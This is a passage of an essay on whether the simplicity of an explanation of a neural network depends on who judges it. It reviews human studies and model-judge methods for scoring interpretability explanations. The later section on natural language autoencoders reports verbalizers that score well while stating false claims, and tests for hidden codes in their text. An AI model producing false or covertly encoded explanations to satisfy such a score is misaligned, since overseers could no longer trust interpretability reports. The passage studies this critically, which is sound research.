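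But the picture has a consequence that we can test. If suitcases differ only in weight and people only in strength, anyone who can lift the heavier of two suitcases can also lift the lighter one. Similarly, suppose each explanation has a fixed complexity $c$, and a judge with capacity $k$ can use every explanation whose complexity is at most $k$. If one judge can use explanation $A$ but not $B$, and another can use $B$ but not $A$, then

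$$c(A) \le k_1 < c(B) \quad\text{and}\quad c(B) \le k_2 < c(A),$$

which is impossible, because $A$ would have to be both less and more complex than $B$.

Suppose a network reads electrocardiograms, and researchers have two explanations that predict its output equally well. The first names a heart condition that the network detects, and the second describes the same pattern in terms of frequencies and phases. A cardiologist may be able to use only the first, and a signal engineer with no medical training only the second. A single ranking of explanations by complexity can't account for both judges, however much complexity we assume each can handle.

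A defender of fixed simplicity could answer that the engineer lacks a concept rather than capacity, and that the simplicity of the explanations hasn't changed. This position is consistent, but it requires choosing a language in which to measure simplicity, which brings back the difficulties that Goodman and Lewis raised. Nor would the resulting number help the cardiologist or the engineer choose an explanation. A fixed measure can still be useful for other purposes, just as a word count, which is the same for every reader, helps estimate how much paper a document needs.

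Hu's defence of Hempel suggests another way to keep simplicity fixed. Hu imagines ideal scientists, who can tell whether each statement in an explanation is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the theory elsewhere. An explanation is objectively good if it would give them understanding, and any two of them would agree about it. Perhaps the simplest explanation is the one that ideal scientists would find simplest.

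Appealing to ideal scientists works less well for simplicity than for goodness. If they can always see whether a conclusion follows, however many premises there are, they could work directly from a network's billions of weights and would not need anything shorter. If we gave them limited memory and a definite set of concepts, they would prefer some explanations to others, but they would then be another particular kind of judge. Hempel's comparison with proofs leads to the same result. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the reader, but its length depends on which theorems the author can cite without proving them.

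The argument that simplicity depends on the judge therefore needs more than the fact that understanding varies. It also needs the fact that judges differ in background knowledge and speed in ways that can reverse which explanation ranks as simpler. This is why the definition $K(A \mid J)$ includes the judge's knowledge.

### Relative does not mean arbitrary

If simplicity depends on the judge, anyone may seem free to call anything simple. Van Fraassen faced a similar objection. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997; first published 1987), Wesley Salmon and Philip Kitcher argued that context alone cannot solve the traditional problems of explanation. Their example was a person who asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and who wants an answer about the influence of the stars. If questioners may choose any relevance relation $R$, a true description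 of the planets' positions would count as relevant, and almost anything could explain almost anything.

*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) argues that the charge that anything can count as an explanation misreads van Fraassen. In his account, accepted science first limits which factors are relevant, and the questioner's interests then select among those. Astrology is not accepted science, so scientists should reject a question that asks for an astrological explanation. This answers the charge, but philosophers who want objectivity to come from the world, and not from current scientific opinion, will find the limit too weak. Researchers who study neural networks don't have to rely on accepted opinion about which factors matter, because they can change any value inside the network and see whether the output changes.

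Van Fraassen compared being an explanation to being a daughter. Every daughter is somebody's daughter, yet whether Anna is Maria's daughter is a fact that a DNA test can settle. Hempel also allowed for facts of this kind. In one of his examples, a teaspoon melts in a cup of hot punch, and a friend asks how that could have happened. The right answer depends on what the friend believes, in this case that no metal melts at so low a temperature. But that belief is false whatever the friend thinks, because Wood's alloy melts in hot punch, and the answer is correct only if the spoon was made of such an alloy.

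Simplicity is relative in the same way. "$A$ is simpler than $B$" is incomplete, like "Anna is older." Adding "for cardiologists who want to predict the network's output on new patients" makes it a complete claim that is true or false. Researchers could test this claim by randomly assigning cardiologists to one explanation or the other, showing them new electrocardiograms, and comparing the accuracy and speed of their predictions. Even if all the cardiologists said beforehand that they found $A$ simpler, they might predict better with $B$.

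The researchers would have to specify the task as well as the judge, since an explanation that is easy to use for rough predictions may be hard to check. They would also have to specify when the judging takes place, because a course in signal processing can change which explanations a cardiologist finds simple. Sometimes the experiment will show that there is no clear winner, because cardiologists are faster with one explanation and more accurate with the other, or because they differ so much among themselves that "cardiologists" is too broad a category.

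### Faithfulness does not depend on the audience

None of this makes faithfulness depend on the judge. Both of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's grades of faithfulness compare an explanation with a model on some set of inputs, without reference to a reader. If someone says that a network flags patients because of their blood pressure, but it actually uses their age, the explanation is unfaithful even if every doctor finds it clear and convincing.

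People who measure faithfulness choose the inputs and how to measure closeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge the second choice by adding "a given metric" to Vaintrob's saying. People also make assumptions when they look for the entities in a network. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, for instance, assume that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. But once people have made these choices, a computer can compare the explanation with the network, and the result is the same whoever reads the explanation. Páez may be right that an approximate explanation is sometimes the best one to offer. A patient and an engineer may tolerate different amounts of error, but the amount of error in the explanation doesn't depend on which of them reads it.

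The contrast between simplicity and faithfulness also bears on whether a simple explanation is more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. Van Fraassen called it a pragmatic virtue, a reason to use a theory but not to believe it, and thought it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. If simplicity depends on the judge, he is at least partly right. One judge finds the prime rule simpler and another finds the ones rule simpler, but the rule the network follows doesn't depend on who is studying it. A judge's preference is evidence about the network only to the extent that the judge's concepts resemble what the network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, in their principle of explanatory optimism, that people can understand every algorithm such networks learn.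 Even if they are right, a network may use an algorithm that people find more complicated than the alternatives.

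## What makes an explanation simple for people?

Researchers have run experiments much like the one imagined for the cardiologists, but mostly with members of the public and explanations that fit on a screen. Computer scientists have measured how quickly and accurately people use different explanations. Psychologists have studied which rules people learn easily and which explanations they find satisfying.

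### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. They used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens like or which medicines suit them. For example, an alien might want dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Because the rules were about aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. An on-screen dictionary listed what belonged to each category, such as which foods count as grains.

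Lage and colleagues gave participants three tasks. In simulation, participants read some facts about an alien and worked out what the system would recommend. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether the answer would change if one of the facts were different. The researchers varied the size of the rule list, the number of newly defined concepts in it, and how often the relevant conditions recurred. They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question.

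| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds per answer, medicine | Extra seconds per answer, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

New concepts had the clearest effect. Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from the shortest lists to the longest added about 10. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food, according to the paper's text, but medicine, judging by the p-values in its table). These results suggest that designers of decision sets, who had tried hard to reduce repetition by stopping rules from overlapping, should have worried more about new concepts.

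People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a list defined a concept on its own line and used its name afterwards than when it wrote out the full condition wherever it applied. Lage and colleagues had not expected this. Naming a concept that recurs often enough makes a text shorter, so an explanation can use fewer bits and still take people longer to use. Lage and colleagues suggested that people may prefer working through one long line to looking in two places, and that the result might differ for familiar concepts. We would expect that difference from the definition $K(A \mid J)$, because a cardiologist already knows what "atrial fibrillation" means, while everyone has to look up a term that an experimenter has just invented.

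### Rules that are easy to learn

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested whether a mathematical measure of simplicity could predict what people find hard to learn. Participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in features such as the size and shape of their nuclei, and learned which belonged to a species and which did not. They then classified all of the amoebas from memory. The species followed 41 logically different types of rule, each involving three or four features.

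Feldman measured each rule by the length of the shortest equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not", counting each mention of a feature as one. "Large and round, or large and not round" reduces to "large", so its length is 1. "Large and round, or neither large nor round" has no shorter version, so its length is 4. People made more mistakes as the length increased. Together, length and whether the species contained the smaller or the larger group of amoebas explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

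Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a concept for people reflects its "intrinsic mathematical complexity", which would support the absolutist, but the length of a formula depends on which connectives count as basic. One of the rules accepts an amoeba if it has an even number of three given features. This rule has length 10 in Feldman's language, and people found it the hardest of the six rules in its family. Adding "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both) to the basic connectives reduces its length to 3, less than that of two rules in the family that people find easier. Feldman's result is therefore better evidence about people than about intrinsic complexity. People seem to learn as though "and", "or" and "not" were basic and "exclusive or" were not.

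The fit is also a little less exact than it first appears. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed some shorter formulas. For instance, one rule to which he assigned length 6 is equivalent to

$$(\neg a \wedge \neg c) \vee (\neg b \wedge c),$$

which has length 4. This ties it with a rule that people learn more easily. In a commentary published with the study, Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond this restricted kind of concept.

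### Which causes people count

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others each caused a different one. When students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. This is reasonable, since having one rare disease is usually more likely than having two.

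In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. Students took these numbers into account, but over a third still chose the single disease when having the other two diseases together was ten times as likely. As a group, they behaved as if they initially believed the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the numbers implied. People were willing to choose the complex explanation when Lombrozo made it unmistakable that it was more likely.

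These experiments counted every cause in an explanation, but Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, showed that people tend to count only the causes that are left unexplained. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. Depression may have caused both problems, or they may have arisen independently. The explanation that includes depression has three causes but leaves only depression unexplained, while the other has two causes, both unexplained. In a version of this example about aliens, 83% of participants chose the explanation with three causes. When the diseases formed a chain, so that both explanations left one cause unexplained, only 44% chose the explanation with more causes. That experiment had just 36 participants, but a second one with 291 supported the same conclusion.

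People therefore don't judge simplicity by parsimony as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, which counts all the entities in an explanation. People might find an explanation of a network with many components simple if one component drove all the others, but Pacer and Lombrozo tested only explanations of diseases.

Later work questions whether people are responding to simplicity at all. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and colleagues trace the preference for fewer causes to people's neglect of causes that are absent. For example, in Lombrozo's most extreme condition, 50 of 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. The odds of having the single disease rather than both of the others are 1 to 10. But if "the single disease" means that disease and nothing else, the odds fall to about 1 to 290, because very few aliens have neither of the common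 diseases. Someone who ignores absent causes will therefore overrate the simpler explanation even if they have no preference for simplicity itself. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* also treats it as unclear whether simplicity plays a distinct role in these judgements.

### When people prefer the more complex explanation

In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues collected real-world explanations, many from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* reports that participants rated explanations with several causes as better than those with fewer.

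Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, proposed a way to reconcile this result with Lombrozo's. Their starting point is the rule for comparing two explanations, $A$ and $B$, of some evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how likely the explanations were before the evidence was seen, and the second compares how likely each one makes the evidence. Suppose a plane crashes with smoke coming from an engine. A fault in the landing system might be 1,000 times as likely beforehand as a combined failure of wings and engine. But if the combined failure makes the crash and the smoke 10,000 times as likely as the landing fault does, then the combined failure is ten times as likely given the evidence.

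Johnson and colleagues argue that people who can't calculate these ratios use two rules of thumb. They take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before the evidence was considered, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. The subject affects which rule dominates. People preferred simple explanations more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes, and more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) found in four studies that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference for simple explanations was strong, modest or reversed depending on how causes and effects were connected.

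Most people expect a large neural network to be complicated. These findings suggest that they may therefore distrust a short explanation of it even if it is accurate, and be impressed by a long one even if they can't use it. However, the experiments asked which explanation people found better or more satisfying, which may not be the one that is easiest for them to use.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

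Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, directly measured how people use a model in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, and some people could see its weights while others saw only its output. The two-feature model started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

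In the first two experiments, participants tried to guess each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model did best, as we would expect from Lipton's definition of simulatability. But those who could see all eight weights did worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this in an analysis they had not planned, although it appeared in both experiments. Eight weights were already too many to help these participants, though that is far fewer than the thousand Lipton thought nobody could hold in mind.

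Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use the model well. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. People who saw the small, transparent model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the large, opaque one.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though seeing the weights might be expected to make it easier to spot. This happened in three of the four experiments. In the other, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the apartment's unusual layout removed the difference.

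Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment. They also noticed that people who couldn't see the weights tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout and predict a lower price. This wrong guess may have helped them reject the model's mistake and keep their own estimates closer to a sensible value.

### Feeling that one understands

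In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then asked for a step-by-step account of how each device works and a new rating. Many people found they could not give such an account, and the ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films. They suggested that one reason is that people can work out a good deal about a device while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they have memorized.

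A diagram of a neural network circuit with a familiar label on each part seems likely to produce the same illusion. If researchers ask readers whether they understand the diagram, the answers measure a feeling of understanding. Researchers could test whether that feeling is justified by asking readers to predict what the network will do without one of those parts.

Ratings and performance also diverged in the experiments on models. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that the model was right. People who saw the small, transparent model reported confidence a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those who saw the large, opaque one, but they did not follow the model more closely. The second experiment found no reliable difference in confidence.

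Lage and colleagues had participants rate how hard each explanation was to use, and these ratings mostly rose and fell with the time participants took. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019) suggests that ratings might be a convenient substitute for timing people. It also notes that the match may be due to the payment scheme, because participants received a fixed fee and earned more per hour by finishing quickly. The ratings were of little use for judging accuracy, which did not change reliably with any kind of complexity. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people presumably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer.

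### Different people, tasks and time limits

General claims about what humans find simple overlook large differences between people. More than half of the people Lage and colleagues recruited did not qualify for the analysis, probably because the rules were of a kind meant for experts. The results describe people who are reasonably comfortable with logic, most of them North Americans under 50. We do not know whether the results also apply to doctors or engineers.

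How hard an explanation is to use also depends on time pressure and the task. In pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply when Lage and colleagues asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit, because people guessed to avoid running out of time. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions about similar rules, and they usually got more of the counterfactual questions wrong.

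However, the kinds of complexity ranked in the same order for all three tasks and for both food and medicine. Simplicity can therefore depend on the judge without the ranking changing for every person or task. People with similar backgrounds may agree enough for designers to rely on general guidelines, at least for short lists of rules.

Studies agree less when they use different explanations and goals. Lage and colleagues cite several in which people understood larger models better, including one in which more complete explanations helped users of a recommendation system understand accurately how it worked. They also cite a study of medical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short ones had the opposite effects. A designer's choice would depend on which of these effects worried them more.

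Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues unintentionally gave an example of how much the judge matters. They invented the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Seeing the same weights seems to have distracted participants from the mistake. The researchers had training and plenty of time, and they were looking for a flaw in the model instead of trying to price an apartment.

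### Should people set the standard?

Some researchers argue that people should be the standard for simplicity because explanations are meant to help people understand. For Lage and colleagues, making models simpler is worthwhile only if it solves the "human-centered task of providing explanation". On this view, a better simplicity score is of no use if people understand no more than before. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hold that users' behaviour should define what counts as interpretable, because model builders' intuitions are unreliable. Their own results support this, since they wrongly expected people to follow the small, transparent model more closely.

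A related argument is that researchers who don't test people rely on their own judgement anyway. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, describe two groups of computer scientists who had each defended a formal theory of good explanation by appealing to intuitions about examples, but whose intuitions conflicted. Pacer and colleagues asked many more people about the same examples and found that theories based only on finding the most probable explanation matched these people's answers poorly.

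The main objection is that people are too easily satisfied. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the audience. People trust explanations that match what they already believe. If their beliefs about a model are wrong, they can rate an explanation highly because it shares the error. Herman expects the problem to grow because journals publish the methods that people rate highest, and other researchers copy them without knowing why they scored well.

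Supporters of human evaluation can reply that this is mainly a reason to distrust ratings. If participants have to predict what the model will do, an explanation that only confirms what they already believe will lead them to wrong answers. This is largely right, but it depends on how researchers score the answers. The alien experiments had no model, and an answer counted as correct if it followed from the rules on the screen. Such a test shows whether people can use an explanation, but they could pass it even if the explanation were unfaithful. The apartment experiments compared people's guesses with the model's actual predictions, so an unfaithful explanation would tend to make the guesses less accurate.

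Even then, the test has to match the purpose of the explanation. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had measured only how well people predicted the small, transparent model's output, they would have judged the model a success. They found the problem because they also tested whether people caught the model's mistakes, using an apartment on which it made a large mistake.

Herman recommends separating faithfulness from appeal while building the explanation. Researchers would first produce the most faithful explanation they can in a given format, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and check it against the model by computer. They would then shorten it for people, perhaps to 10 levels, and could measure how much accuracy the shorter tree loses. They would need human participants only to find out whether people can use it.

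## What is measured when another model is the judge?

The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has about 300,000 neurons, and current models have many more. Researchers can't recruit people to test an explanation of each neuron, so they often use another language model as the judge. They may ask it to rate explanations, or train a small model as a verifier that tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. They may also have the judge use an explanation to predict what a model will do, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with people, and then use a program to compare the predictions with what the model did.

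### Scoring the description of a neuron

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method for neurons in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a GPT-2 neuron, together with the neuron's activity at each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. In a new session, GPT-4 gets the description and some other passages, but not the neuron's activity, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word.
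3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. This correlation is the description's score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

Suppose a neuron responds to vehicles, and a new passage begins "The red truck stopped". The judge's predictions depend on which description it has received:

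| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "vehicles" | Predicted from "colours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| truck | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| stopped | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.99 for "vehicles" and −0.39 for "colours", so "vehicles" gets the higher score.

Bills and colleagues scored a description of every neuron in the largest GPT-2, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or more. A description may score low because it is wrong, because the neuron responds to such a mixture of things that no short description fits, or because the judge is unable to apply a good description. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes, because it measures how well one judge can use one description.

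More recent descriptions do better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, and describe those neurons. A judge model then used the descriptions in several tests.

In the detection test, the judge used a description of a neuron to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. But a vague description can pass this test. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, a judge given the description "American states" will usually be right, because random passages rarely mention any state. The test would reveal the mistake only if it included passages about other states, such as Nebraska.

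In the simulation test, the judge predicted a neuron's activity word by word. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the network worse at predicting text, and then replaced its real values with the judge's predictions. Where neurons were highly active, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test improves on a plain correlation because an error counts for more when the network depends more on the neuron.

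The judge also wrote new passages to activate each neuron, and these made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Running the network is enough to confirm this result, but a description can pass the test and still be incomplete. For example, one neuron that Tigges and colleagues examined responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Passages about Colorado could activate it strongly even if its description omitted tornadoes.

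All of these tests concern when a neuron fires, not what it contributes to the network's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. A judge might use such a description to predict the firing accurately without being able to identify what the neuron does. Even the simulation test could miss this, because the judge supplies only a level of activity and the network itself produces the effect.

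### What model judges make possible

The main advantage of a model judge is scale. In recent experiments by Antonin Poché and colleagues, scoring one explanation method in one format took 10,000 predictions. A person spending 20 seconds on each would need about 56 hours, and the experiments compared seven methods in several formats.

Model judges also make experiments easier to repeat. Anyone with the same open model, instructions and settings can rerun a test and expect nearly the same result, whereas a new group of people may differ from the last one. A language model can also start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give the same judge the same question with and without an explanation. People can't choose to forget an explanation they have seen, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to compare different groups.

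Finally, a model can take only minutes to read an explanation as long as several novels. This could matter a great deal, because Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies that a completely faithful explanation of a capable model has to be long. However, a model's ability to use such an explanation shows only that the explanation is simple enough for that model. This is the right thing to measure when the user will be another AI system, such as an agent that audits models, but when the users will be people, researchers have to check separately whether the model's judgments match human ones.

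### When the judge already knows the answer

In 2025 Poché and colleagues introduced ConSim, which uses a model judge to score explanations of text classifiers, such as those that sort biographies by profession or film reviews into positive and negative. The judge, which they call a simulator, reads a description of the task and an explanation of the classifier, usually with 20 example texts and the classifier's decisions on them. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's decisions, whether or not those decisions were right.

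A year later, several of the same researchers identified two serious problems with this kind of test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of explanation using six datasets and four simulators. The explanations were lists of concepts that the classifier relies on, scores for each word's contribution to a decision, or justifications in ordinary language. With three of the simulators, explanations raised the scores, but the gains were small compared with how much scores varied from one setting to another. With the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, explanations lowered the scores.

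The simulators did well without any explanation. Even when they saw only the task description and the names of the classes, with no examples and none of the classifier's decisions, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is surprisingly high, because the researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. If $c$ is the share of the classifier's correct decisions that a simulator matches, and $e$ is the share of its errors that the simulator matches, then

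$$\text{score} = \frac{c + e}{2}.$$

A simulator that always gives the true label matches every correct decision and no errors, so it scores 0.5. For a score of 0.7, $c + e$ must be 1.4. Since $c$ can't be more than 1, $e$ must be at least 0.4, so the simulators matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its decisions. If they matched only 90% of the correct decisions, they must have matched half of the errors.

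The simulators presumably made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, perhaps because some texts were misleading, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's. Poché and colleagues hypothesize that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and change few of their answers in response to an explanation.

Several other results fit this hypothesis. Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label almost every time, whatever information they received. Good and bad explanations could also get the same score. Two methods both averaged 0.712 for a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" as evidence for a dentist and the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty"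 as evidence against.

Explanations helped most when the simulators could not easily solve the task themselves, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance in online comments. Instructing simulators to imitate the classifier, even where they would disagree with it, did not help and generally lowered the score. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that the simulators ignored the explanations.

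To guard against this shortcut, ConSim replaces the class names in some tests with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score highly just by giving the names away. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that consisted only of class names, listing "surgeon" as the concept behind one of the numbered labels. This conveys nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a description of the profession could also reveal what a label means.

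In both kinds of test, much of the score came from what the simulator already knew. A judge who already knows a lot can make an explanation look sufficient by supplying what the explanation lacks. Under the definition $K(A \mid J)$, the shortest sufficient explanation is empty if $J$ already contains enough to predict the classifier's decisions. That is correct about what this judge needs for this task, but it does not show how the classifier works. Lage and colleagues used imaginary aliens to guard against the same problem with human judges.

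An obvious remedy is to subtract the score that the judge gets without an explanation. If $S(J, A)$ is the score of judge $J$ with explanation $A$, the explanation's contribution is

$$S(J, A) - S(J, \varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no explanation. This corrects for a judge who can solve the task unaided, but not for leaked names, because a leak really does improve the judge's predictions.

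Poché and colleagues therefore recommend always including an explanation that only leaks the names, as a baseline for the real ones. They also recommend using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, since these reveal what is peculiar to it, and choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. Researchers should test several simulators and report the results for each one, with enough repetitions for stable estimates. They should also report how large the differences are, not only whether they are statistically significant.

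They also recommend preferring more capable simulators. This may help, since Llama-3.1-8B, the simulator that reversed the pattern, also matched the classifiers less often, perhaps because it was less capable. But a more capable model also knows more, so it has more opportunities to answer without using the explanation. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because no simulator had more than about 15 billion weights and none reasoned step by step before answering.

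### Putting a network's activity into words

Researchers can also use a model judge to train a model that writes explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the activation, $\hat{h}$. The score is

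$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many texts. FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by another model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbalizer for paragraphs that led to accurate reconstructions, while training the reconstructor to use those paragraphs better. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

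The paragraphs don't have to be true, or even readable, to score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the paragraphs, changing their order and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying mainly on the exact wording. However, the writing got worse during training, and the verbalizer's paragraphs still contained many false claims about the text the model had read.

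In a more severe test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one on starting descriptions that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had deliberately filled with false statements. At the end of training, another model judge rated 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims implausible, but that autoencoder still scored 0.68, almost as high as the first one's 0.70. A person who checked its explanations against the original texts would have rejected nearly all of their claims.

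The paper suggests two reasons for this result. Even when Claude wrote false descriptions, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. An autoencoder trained using only the part of each description about the last word still scored 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn to decode, with similar texts leading to similar falsehoods. Paraphrasing would not necessarily expose such a code, because a paraphrase of a false claim keeps its meaning.

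The reconstructor is an extreme example of a judge with background knowledge. It starts as a copy of the network under study, up to the layer that produced the activation, so it already processes words as that network does. A brief hint may be enough for it to rebuild an activation that a person could not work out from the same text.

The score does encourage brevity. In another experiment, every starting description included the added sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Training removed it in fewer than 100 steps, probably because each explanation could have at most 150 tokens and the sentence carried no information about the activation. With the length limit, the score rewards explanations that are concise for the reconstructor, but people may not find them informative.

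These experiments used a small, older model and a fifth of the training data Anthropic had used for it. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes more accurate claims. About 64% of its claims about the general theme of a text are plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoder that got almost everything wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to check individual claims with the reconstructor by deleting them one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim reduced the reconstruction's accuracy more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which claims in a given explanation were true.

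### Testing the text in other ways

The score is a poor guide to truth, so the better evidence for these explanations comes from other tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

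In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore searched for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

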